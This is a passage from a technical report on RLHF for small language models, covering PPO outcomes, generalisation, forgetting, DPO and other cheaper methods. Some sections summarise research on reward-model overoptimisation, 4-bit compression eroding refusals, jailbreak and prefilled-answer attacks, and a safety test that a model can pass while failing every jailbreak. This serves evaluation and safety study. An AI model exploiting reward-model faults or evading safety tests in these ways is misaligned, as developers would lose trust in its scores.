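No run with a perplexity above 20 improved significantly, as the rule predicts, but only three of the eight runs below 20 did. The gain on Wikipedia text is also doubtful, because fifteen tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about a quarter of the time.

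The type of text explains the results about as well as perplexity does. PPO did not raise the reward on news for any model, even though perplexity there ranged from 12.7 to 70.3. On stories, it raised the reward for every model except the smallest. Every model had its lowest perplexity on stories, so this experiment doesn't show whether PPO worked there because the models were fluent or because simple stories were easier for the reward models to score. Haque and colleagues' second condition, a reward model that can distinguish between responses, might explain the failures on news. But they give no threshold for it, so a developer can't use it to predict a failure.

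Size could also explain the pattern. All three gains came from the models with 360 and 410 million parameters, and none of the nine runs with smaller models improved significantly. SmolLM2-135M was nearly as fluent on stories as Pythia-410M, but its estimated win rate was 53.0%, compared with 59.9% for Pythia-410M. With 200 test prompts, that gap could be due to chance, and the larger models also had larger LoRA adapters. Size alone doesn't guarantee a gain, since Pythia-410M had both the largest gain in reward and the largest loss.

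It is also unclear whether the three gains are real improvements, because the reward model used in training also judged the results. Haque and colleagues calculated the win rates from the average and spread of that model's scores, not by counting wins. Word overlap with the original text, an independent measure, fell after PPO in all three runs, and on Wikipedia it dropped from 0.206 to 0.141. Good continuations can use different words, so this doesn't prove that quality fell, and only human readers or another judge could settle whether it did. Each combination also had only one run, and a second might have gone differently.

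The paper also claims that its models outperform public instruction-tuned models while using far less training data. Its SmolLM2-360M scored higher than the official instruction-tuned version on stories and Wikipedia text, but it had already done so after SFT, before any PPO. The official version scored higher on news. The data saving is also smaller than it sounds, because both versions start from the same pretrained model.

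### From half a billion to 3 billion parameters

Evaluations by independent judges are more encouraging at around 1 billion parameters. They include human judgements of InstructGPT and of Bai and colleagues' models, and GPT-4's preference for the OPT-1.3B model that Santacroce and colleagues trained with LoRA and PPO. However, success was not reliable, since two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs overoptimised.

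Most other results in this range come from maths problems with a verifiable reward. They don't show that a small model can learn human preferences, but they do show that reinforcement learning can change it for the better, and the score can't be the product of a faulty reward model. verl's *Algorithm Baselines* lists results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems:

| Model | Before | After SFT | After PPO |
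|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 36.4 | – | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 23.9 | 52.06 | 64.02 |

Gemma's results are more informative because they separate the two stages. Gemma gained 40 points, 28 from SFT and 12 from PPO. Qwen went straight to PPO, so some of its 20-point gain might have been achievable with SFT.

A model with 0.6 billion parameters can gain even more, or lose everything, depending on the training settings. The Korean guide *추론 모델을 PyTorch로 직접 만드는 11시간 영상 강의* (2026) describes experiments from a course by Sebastian Raschka, who trained the base version of Qwen3-0.6B on maths with GRPO. The model scored 15.2% on MATH-500 before training.

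| Version of Qwen3-0.6B | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 15.2% |
| GRPO without a KL term, 50 steps | 47.4% |
| Original GRPO settings with a KL term, 100 steps | 0.4% |
| Official reasoning model | 48.2% |

Training took about 20 GB of memory with eight rollouts of up to 512 tokens. The two GRPO runs differed in length as well as in the KL term, so the term may not be the only cause of the collapse. The result doesn't justify dropping the KL penalty from RLHF, where the reward is learned. But someone who saw only the failed run could easily have concluded that the model was too small to learn.

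### Why training fails on small models

Faulty engineering is the explanation for failure with the clearest evidence. Qwen3-0.6B ended at 47.4% or 0.4% depending on its settings, and the frozen adapter would have stopped a model of any size from learning. Engineering can't explain every failure, though, because the 70-million-parameter Pythia still gained nothing after Haque and colleagues fixed the three faults they found.

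Many projects shrink the policy and the reward model together, so a weak reward model is easy to mistake for a weak policy. Bai and colleagues separated the two by training policies of all seven sizes twice, once with a 52-billion-parameter reward model and once with one the same size as the policy. With the smaller reward models, training eventually led to poor scores from the 52-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues' two failed runs also had a poor reward model.

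Avoiding this problem takes fairly little memory. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model takes up 3.4 GB at 16 bits, so a developer training a 360-million-parameter policy can usually use one several times the policy's size. Haque and colleagues used reward models as small as 70 million parameters, and their smallest policies might have learned more from a larger one.

Another possible cause is that the reward rarely varies, which is a bigger risk for small models because they fail more problems. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) found a related pattern even in a model with 7 billion parameters, which was tested on 30 competition problems as it trained on other maths problems. Most of the problems it could not solve in 32 attempts before training were still unsolved at the end, and most of the improvement came from problems it could already solve some of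 the time.

With a learned reward, a small model whose responses are all about equally poor may learn mostly from noise in the scores.

Poor starting models and limited capacity are the hardest causes to tell apart, because a smaller model is usually also less fluent. One approach is to keep the model's size fixed and vary its pretraining. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) did this by applying reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward to versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining. The model could already improve after about 4 billion tokens, 0.1% of the 4 trillion used for SmolLM2-360M. Because a model can learn from its own responses this early, a strict fluency threshold is less plausible, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

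Testing capacity would require the opposite experiment, with models of different sizes that are equally fluent on the same text. The experiment would also need the same reward model for every size, comparable adapters, several runs of each model and an independent judge. Haque and colleagues' experiment meets none of these conditions fully, and Bai and colleagues' policies differed in fluency as well as size. A 100-million-parameter model may lack the capacity to benefit from RLHF on open-ended chat, but these experiments don't show that it does.

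A developer can check whether a particular model could benefit from PPO before running it. The model writes eight responses to each of a few hundred prompts, the reward model scores them, and people compare the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt without knowing which is which. If they usually prefer the higher-scoring one, the model can already write better responses and the reward model can identify them. If they can't see a difference, more SFT or a better reward model is likely to help more than reinforcement learning.

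## Does the learned behaviour hold, within and beyond the training distribution?

Behaviour learned through RLHF usually holds on prompts like those used in training. On moderately different prompts, it holds about as well as behaviour learned through SFT, and sometimes better. Later changes to the model can weaken the behaviour more than different prompts do. In one experiment, further training on company documents cut an 8-billion-parameter assistant's score for following instructions from 85% to 45%. In another, two common ways of compressing a 1-billion-parameter model removed most of its refusals of harmful requests.

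### Four kinds of stability

A model's behaviour can be stable in one respect and unstable in another, so each kind of stability needs its own test.

| Stable across | Test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Similar prompts | Run the model on unused prompts from the same source as the training prompts | How often the behaviour appears, with a margin of error |
| Training runs | Repeat the training with different random seeds | The spread of scores between runs |
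| Unfamiliar prompts | Run the model on prompts from a different source | The score, and the generalisation gap |
| Later changes | Run the model on the same prompts before and after further training or compression | The change in the rate, and how many answers changed in each direction |

The generalisation gap is the score on familiar prompts minus the score on unfamiliar ones. It can be misleading if reported without the two scores, because a model that does equally badly on both has no gap.

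### Why behaviour is most reliable near the training prompts

Reinforcement learning raises the average reward over the training prompts. If a kind of prompt is missing from them, no update corrects the policy's answers to it. Those answers still change, because the same weights produce every answer, but they may not improve. Suppose a developer trains a model to be brief and warm when customers ask about deliveries and refunds. The model may also be brief and warm when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, but its answers to such requests were never scored during training.

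The reward model has a similar limit. The developer trains it on preference pairs from a certain range of prompts, and the policy then generates rollouts for similar prompts, so the reward model scores mostly familiar text, at least until overoptimisation begins. Adding new kinds of prompts to the reinforcement learning stage gives the policy practice on them, but the reward model may score the responses less accurately without new preference pairs.

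More data helps within the same range of prompts. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, proved an upper limit on the generalisation error that shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves that limit. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features, so it gives no guarantee for prompts whose features were missing from the data.

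### From Reddit posts to news articles

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reports the standard experiment on unfamiliar prompts. It compared SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, using models based on Llama 7B. Each method's score was the share of its answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer.

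| Task | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts | Order of scores on unfamiliar prompts | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Reddit posts | News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Instructions | Synthetic instructions | AlpacaEval, a mixture of public test sets | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Instructions | Synthetic instructions | Instructions with several linked steps | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF than for SFT |

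RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test, but it was already ahead on familiar prompts. Only the multi-step instructions gave clear evidence that RLHF generalises better. The effect was smaller in direct comparisons on AlpacaEval, where RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher than on familiar prompts.

The reward model was only slightly less accurate on news, agreeing with human choices on 71.6% of pairs compared with 75.8% on Reddit. Annotators also agreed with each other less often about news. Kirk and colleagues conclude that best-of-16 performed worse on news because the SFT model wrote worse summaries, not because the reward model chose badly. A developer can check a reward model's accuracy on a new kind of prompt by collecting a few hundred labelled pairs. If it is still accurate, training on those prompts is a reasonable next step.

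### The same experiment on smaller models

Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT models of 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They split the Reddit posts in three ways: by length (training on short posts and testing on long ones), by sentiment (training on more negative posts and testing on more positive ones), and by forum (training on a relationships forum and testing on other forums). A separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all the preference data, scored the summaries.

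Averaged over the three splits, RLHF again generalised better than SFT, and its generalisation gap shrank as model size increased. Best-of-16 outperformed SFT only above 350 million parameters. Below that size, using a larger model improved the summaries but not the reward model. This is consistent with the evidence that weak reward models often limit the performance of very small policies.

These results are less certain than the ones for Llama 7B. The judge learned from the same human choices as the reward models used in training, so it may share their faults and overrate policies that exploit those faults.

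Kirk and colleagues saw little difference between random seeds in SFT and RLHF, but more in reward model training. On the same task, however, Huang and colleagues found that two of their four 1-billion-parameter runs overoptimised. A fair test requires retraining the reward model for each seed, because a developer who repeats only the reinforcement learning stage with the same reward model may underestimate how much results would vary if the whole project were repeated.

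### Less variety in the answers

RLHF makes a model's answers to the same prompt much more alike. Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted distinct words and phrases, and used a separate language model to estimate how much the summaries differed in meaning. They also compared summaries of different posts. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the SFT model's variety, then the RLHF model's.

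| OPT model | Wording, same post | Meaning, same post | Meaning, different posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.81 → 0.15 | 0.50 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| 350 million | 0.80 → 0.15 | 0.46 → 0.12 | 0.73 → 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.81 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.80 → 0.16 | 0.45 → 0.13 | 0.74 → 0.70 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.79 → 0.07 | 0.45 → 0.06 | 0.73 → 0.73 |

Much of this loss is welcome in a summarising tool, since users want a post to get much the same summary each time. It is a drawback for writing stories or suggesting ideas. It may also make a second round of reinforcement learning less effective, because GRPO learns from differences between rollouts for the same prompt.

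Less variety across summaries of different posts is harder to justify. Variety fell most in the 125-million-parameter model and did not fall in the largest. The smallest model may have learned a few stock phrases that score well whatever the post is about. A developer could spot them by reading 20 summaries in a row.

Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 1.0 on Llama 7B, and higher coefficients made the summaries both worse and less varied. This is surprising, because a strong penalty should keep the policy close to the SFT model, whose summaries vary a lot.

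Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the loss of variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a follow-up study, measured variety in next-token predictions and in complete outputs at each stage of training. It found that SFT and reward-based training affect variety differently. The loss may also depend on the task. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in their first tests on instructions, though their measures were designed for short texts.

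### A safety test with a statistical guarantee

An average score on a test set could be good by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by adding a formal test at the end of training. Their method, HC-RLHF, has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on labels for helpfulness and a separate cost model on labels for harmfulness. A higher cost means a more harmful response.
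2. Set aside some of the prompts for the final test.
3. Train the policy on the rest to raise the reward, while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a limit.
4. Have the policy answer the test prompts, and score the answers with the cost model.
5. Calculate an upper bound on the true average cost. If the bound is within the limit, return the model. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

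With a limit of zero, the model passes if

$$\bar{c} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \;\le\; 0$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average cost over $m$ test answers, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. The developer chooses $\delta$, the highest acceptable probability of returning an unsafe model. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1, the average cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 4. With 100 test prompts, the bound is about +0.02 and the model fails. With 400, the bound is about −0.24 and the same model passes, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average cost.

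The developer can use the test prompts only once, because retraining after a failure and retesting on the same prompts until a version passes invalidates the guarantee.

Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole HC-RLHF procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with $\delta$ at 0.1, and it never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would still be a 4% chance of no failures in 30 runs. They also trained Llama 3.2 3B once at each of five cost limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the final test, missed the two strictest. On 100 answers, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's model more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. A model can therefore meet the constraint and still be helpful, at least at this size.

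The guarantee covers only prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its training) and harmless answers to everything else. Each harmful answer has a harm score of 6, and each harmless one has a score of −1. If jailbreaks make up 2% of the test prompts, the average score is −0.86 and the model passes easily. If they make up 20% of prompts after release, the average is +0.4, although the model hasn't changed. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection and that harmful prompts may become more common.

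The same example shows that a model can pass while failing on every jailbreak, because the test limits only the average. A developer who cares about a particular kind of prompt should use a separate test set for it.

The guarantee also depends on the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which determines only the differences between scores, so a developer needs human labels to interpret a cost of zero. Safe RLHF adds terms to the loss that separate the costs of harmful and harmless responses.

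### Why further training can undo it

Fine-tuning on new data often weakens what a model learned in RLHF, even if the new data is harmless. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain this by the amount of data behind each behaviour. They treat a language model as a program that compresses all its training data at once, and derive a rule similar to the one for springs in a row:

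$$|\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \text{the same for every dataset}$$

$|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of a dataset, and $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is how far a disturbance, such as further fine-tuning, moves the model from that dataset. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the data used to shape the model's behaviour, the same disturbance damages the learned behaviour about 1,000 times as much as it damages the pretraining.

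They tested two predictions. To see whether models resist new behaviour, they saved Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny.

The other prediction was that models return quickly to their old behaviour. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. In the second round, scores dropped sharply, then levelled off. Models given more examples in the first round started higher but fell faster and ended lower.

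Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was also steeper in larger models. This suggests that small models may retain learned behaviour slightly better. However, the drop was also faster in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, and developers now pretrain small models on trillions of tokens.

The effect of size has a simpler explanation. Larger models usually learn more from each example, so they may just have learned the opposite behaviour faster, without any pull towards pretraining. All the experiments used SFT, so they don't show whether behaviour learned through RLHF is more or less durable.

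### On-policy training forgets less

How much a model loses in later training depends partly on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method, then measured how much the models had lost on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and instruction following. At the same accuracy on the new task, the SFT models had lost much more than the GRPO models, which had lost almost nothing.

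How much a model forgot depended on how far it had moved from the original model on the new task's prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\,\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before the new training and $\pi$ is the model after it. This explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. The size of the change in the weights was a much poorer guide. A developer can measure the divergence during training without any data from the old tasks, by generating responses with the original model and comparing the probabilities that the two versions assign to them.

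GRPO changes the model less than SFT does because it trains on the model's own responses, to which the model already assigned high probability. SFT can train it towards text it would never have produced. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation with a version of reinforcement learning that used only correct responses, and it caused as little forgetting as GRPO. An offline method that used both correct and incorrect responses caused about as much forgetting as SFT. SFT on responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning also caused as little forgetting as reinforcement learning, so the data seems to matter more than the algorithm.

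However, Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made their smallest models worse at benchmarks. A verifiable reward stops rising when every answer is correct, but a learned reward can keep rising as the policy moves further from the starting model. By Shenfeld and colleagues' rule, that greater distance should mean more forgetting.

### An assistant that forgot how to follow instructions

In October 2025, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* described a common situation for small models, in which a company trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents to build an assistant that knew them. One test measured the model's knowledge of the documents, and another, IF-eval, measured how well it followed instructions.

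| Version of Qwen3-8B | Knowledge of documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

The chat data consisted of public prompts with answers by the original Qwen3-8B. Mixing it in prevented most of the damage, but no proportion of chat data fully preserved the original score. With LoRA, the model learned less about the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

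Distillation restored most of that ability. The retrained model wrote answers to chat prompts, and the original model calculated the probability it would have given each token. Training then penalised tokens to which the original gave a lower probability than the retrained model did. If the retrained model gave a token a probability of 50% and the original gave it 5%, the penalty was ln 10, or about 2.3. The knowledge score also rose, even though the distillation used no company documents.

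This repair needs no new labels or reward model, only a copy of the model from before the damage, so a developer should keep the RLHF version of a model after training it further. The evidence comes from one model and one company. It also relies on IF-eval, which uses a program to check instructions such as word limits, so it doesn't show whether distillation would also restore tact or a preferred tone.

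Training the model on its own answers with SFT is not a safe substitute. When Thinking Machines did this with Qwen3-32B, the model's instruction-following score fell. Each batch is a small sample that differs slightly from the model's overall behaviour, so training on it makes the model drift. The fixed set of answers then no longer matches what the model would produce.

Thinking Machines suggests that behaviour learned through reinforcement learning is fragile because the training changes only a small part of the network, but this explanation is doubtful. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the changes were sparse because BF16 rounding had erased many small updates. Training in 32-bit numbers produced changes throughout the network and gave the same performance.

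### Compression can change refusals

Most small models run in a compressed form, usually with 4-bit weights, so the version people use is rarely the version the developer tested. Research on the effects of compression has focused on refusals of harmful requests, because they are easy to count. These studies use released models and don't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared compressed versions of six models with up to 7 billion parameters. AWQ and GPTQ are two common 4-bit compression methods. The quality score measures how closely a model's text matches reference answers, and the changes are in percentage points.

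| Model | Method | Change in quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A developer who checked only quality would have approved all six. Testing only knowledge can lead to the same mistake. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on one set of medical questions better than any other model at 4 bits, but its refusals of harmful medical requests fell the most.

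Other 4-bit formats did much less damage. As judged by a language model, refusals in Kadadekar's six models changed by at most 2.7 points with Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp format. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found no shift in the two models it tested with Q4_K_M.

The default 4-bit format of another program, mlx-lm, did shift the behaviour of two models, in opposite directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B did not change significantly on those prompts. But when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the compressed version produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in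 either test.

To find the cause, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random changes of the same size, which on average had almost no effect on refusals. Reversing the real errors reversed the shift, and halving them in Llama 3.2 3B still reduced compliance by 5.8 points. The effect therefore depends on the particular errors that a format produces in a particular model, and the number of bits predicts it poorly.

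Individual answers are also a poor guide to overall behaviour, because even 8-bit compression changed the judged outcome on 3% to 10% of prompts while the overall rates stayed about the same. A useful test is to give both versions the same prompts and count the changes in each direction. For Llama 3.2 3B, 54 of 400 jailbreak prompts went from compliance to refusal and 13 went the other way, a split too uneven to be explained by chance. If 10% of answers change, 400 prompts are enough to measure the overall shift to within about three percentage points.

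Compression may also affect how varied the answers are, but the evidence is limited. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), Mistral 7B answered 30 questions ten times each. By a strict standard of similarity, all ten answers were alike for 6.7% of questions at both 4-bit and 8-bit precision. By a looser standard, the figures were 63.3% at 4 bits and 26.7% at 8 bits.

The smallest models have the least need for heavy compression. A 1-billion-parameter model takes up about 1 GB at 8 bits, compared with 0.5 GB at 4 bits, and in both Kadadekar's and Kaya's tests, 8-bit versions refused about as often as the originals.

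## Do cheaper ways of training do as well?

Cheaper methods often come close to reinforcement learning, and learning from a good larger model can beat it. In a comparison on preference data, direct preference optimisation (DPO) scored one to three points below PPO, a reinforcement learning method, on most skills. On maths and code, an 8-billion-parameter model gained more from a larger model's feedback than from reinforcement learning, using a tenth of the GPU time. But most of the evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, and a larger model can pass on only the preferences it already has.

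Each method leaves out a different part of RLHF:

| Method | Preference pairs | Reward model | Rollouts during training | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SFT | No | No | No | Optional, to write the responses |
| SFT on the best-scored samples | Yes | Yes | No, one batch beforehand | No |
| DPO | Yes | No | No | No |
| On-policy distillation | No | No | Yes | Yes |

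### Supervised training alone

A developer who stops after SFT pays mainly for the example responses. Training Qwen3-8B for one pass through ten thousand examples of 500 tokens each (5 million tokens) would cost about $2 at Tinker's price.

The responses used to be expensive because people had to write them. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that AI-written data made experiments cheaper and faster, but that it worked only once models as good as GPT-4 arrived. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were not reliable enough to write or judge training data.

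The last few points of accuracy are expensive to gain with SFT because they take much more data. Thinking Machines trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on 400,000 prompts, mostly maths, with reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Extending the trend suggests that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts, five times as many.

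Adding more examples to SFT also doesn't make up for having no worse answers to compare them with. RLHF scored higher than SFT in all of Kirk and colleagues' tests on Llama 7B.

### Training on the best-scored samples

A developer who already has a reward model can use it without reinforcement learning, through a method called rejection sampling. The language model generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the language model on the highest-scoring one. This method doesn't use a critic or a probability ratio, or require copying new weights to the generation engine after every step, so many of the faults that spoil PPO runs can't occur.

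The saving in compute is moderate, because the model still has to generate all the responses. Sixteen responses to each of 4,000 prompts make 64,000, the same number as in the $28 chat run on Tinker. Generating them and reading the prompts still costs $14, but training on the 4,000 winning responses costs about $0.90 instead of $14. The total is about $15 instead of $28, and neither figure includes the reward model.

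The possible improvement from one round is limited. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 4 responses is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 above it, and the best of 64 is 2.3 above it. A policy that exactly reproduced this selection would have a KL divergence from the original model of at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses per prompt. For 16 responses the limit is 1.8, while the two runs in which Huang and colleagues saw overoptimisation reached about 50 and 85. One round is therefore fairly safe, though it can still teach the model any bias of the reward model, such as a liking for long answers. Going further takes another round, with new responses from the updated model.

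Lambert lists rejection sampling, DPO and PPO as the usual ways to optimise a model against a reward model or an AI judge. DeepSeek R1's developers used rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning, so it can complement reinforcement learning as well as replace it.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. It relies on the formula for the policy that would maximise the RLHF objective exactly. With its normalising term written out, the formula is

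$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over every possible response. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So any policy implies a reward, namely the one for which that policy would be the best possible. The reward model's Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they have the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels out. Substituting the policy being trained, $\pi$, for $\pi^{*}$ gives the DPO loss:

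$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. Everything in this loss is a probability that the two models can compute from existing text, so the developer can train the policy on preference pairs much as in SFT.

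Take the two replies to the panicking user, with invented log-probabilities and $\beta$ at 0.1:

| | Warm reply (preferred) | Blunt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −60 | −40 |
| Log-probability after some training | −55 | −43 |
| Change | +5 | −3 |
| Implied reward | +0.5 | −0.3 |

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implied rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.69. After training, the rewards differ by 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% chance that an annotator prefers the warm reply, and the loss is 0.37. The blunt reply is still far more probable than the warm one, because the loss depends only on how much each reply's probability has changed.

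The policy can reach the same loss while becoming less likely to write the reply people prefer. Suppose the warm reply's log-probability had fallen to −62 and the blunt one's to −50. The implied rewards would be −0.2 and −1.0, so the gap and the loss would be the same as before. The lost probability would go to other responses, which no annotator has compared. A developer should therefore log the probability of the preferred responses as well as the loss.

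DPO needs half as much memory as PPO because it doesn't use a critic or a reward model. At 7 billion parameters, it needs 126 GB. The reference model's probabilities for a fixed dataset never change, so the program can save more memory by computing them once and then unloading that model.

If an efficient program can run RLHF for a few dollars, DPO mainly saves engineering time, because it does not reduce the cost of the labels.

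### A comparison from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

The most systematic comparison of these methods on small models uses a maths task. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the methods used the same software, optimiser and learning rate. The study took about 235 H100 GPU-hours, which Li prices at $705.

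Li trained the models on 7,473 grade-school math problems from GSM8K and tested them on 1,319 others. SFT used the worked solutions that come with the dataset, and DPO used pairs of the model's own answers. The online reinforcement learning method was a form of GRPO with four rollouts per problem, a verifiable reward and no KL penalty. Li also tested SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token.

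The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter models used LoRA, and the others trained all their weights.

| Parameters | Before | SFT | DPO | SimPO | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 26.1 | 32.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 38.7 | 58.0 |
| 3 billion | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 6.9 | – |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.8 | – |

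At 1.5 billion parameters, online training scored highest, 3.6 points above SFT. It took 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.23 for SFT and 0.33 for DPO. At $3.28 per GPU-hour, the online run would cost about $9.20, the SFT run about $0.75 and the DPO run about $1.10. Scores varied by about 0.6 points between random seeds, so the ranking on this task is probably not due to chance.

At 0.5 billion parameters, online training used 6.1 GPU-hours, 87 times as many as SFT or DPO, and scored 1.5 points lower. That gap is 20 questions and could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra compute helped. The ratio of 87 may not apply elsewhere. Oddly, the online run took 183 minutes on the smaller model and 84 on the larger one, though both runs used two GPUs.

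The choice of online algorithm mattered more than the choice between online and offline training. One variant of GRPO scored 0.15% at 0.5 billion parameters and 5.2% at 1.5 billion, far below the untrained models. By contrast, none of 19 modifications of DPO significantly beat the original in five runs each at 1.5 billion parameters. The best, ORPO, averaged 4.1 points higher than DPO, and five runs are too few to rule out a real gain of that size. Still, a small team gives up little by starting with plain DPO.

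### What the scores measure

Li's study has a weakness that affects all its results, which is that the scores depend heavily on the format of the answers. The main count accepts an answer only in the expected format. A more lenient count searches the response for the right number. For the two largest sizes, the counts differ a great deal:

| | 3 billion, strict | 3 billion, lenient | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, lenient |
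|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The 3-billion-parameter figures come from Li's original runs, so two of them differ slightly from the first table. SFT and DPO improved this model by the strict count, but every method made it 19 to 22 points worse by the lenient count. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO beats DPO by the strict count but trails it by four points by the lenient count. Much of SimPO's rise from worst at small sizes to best at 7 billion, which Li emphasises, therefore comes from formatting.

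Other measurements of the same models also suggest that the gains came partly from format. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives GSM8K scores for the base versions of Qwen2.5, which have had no instruction training. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model scored 68.5%, ten points above Li's best trained model of that size. The prompts differed, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but Li's training seems to have recovered ability that the models already had.

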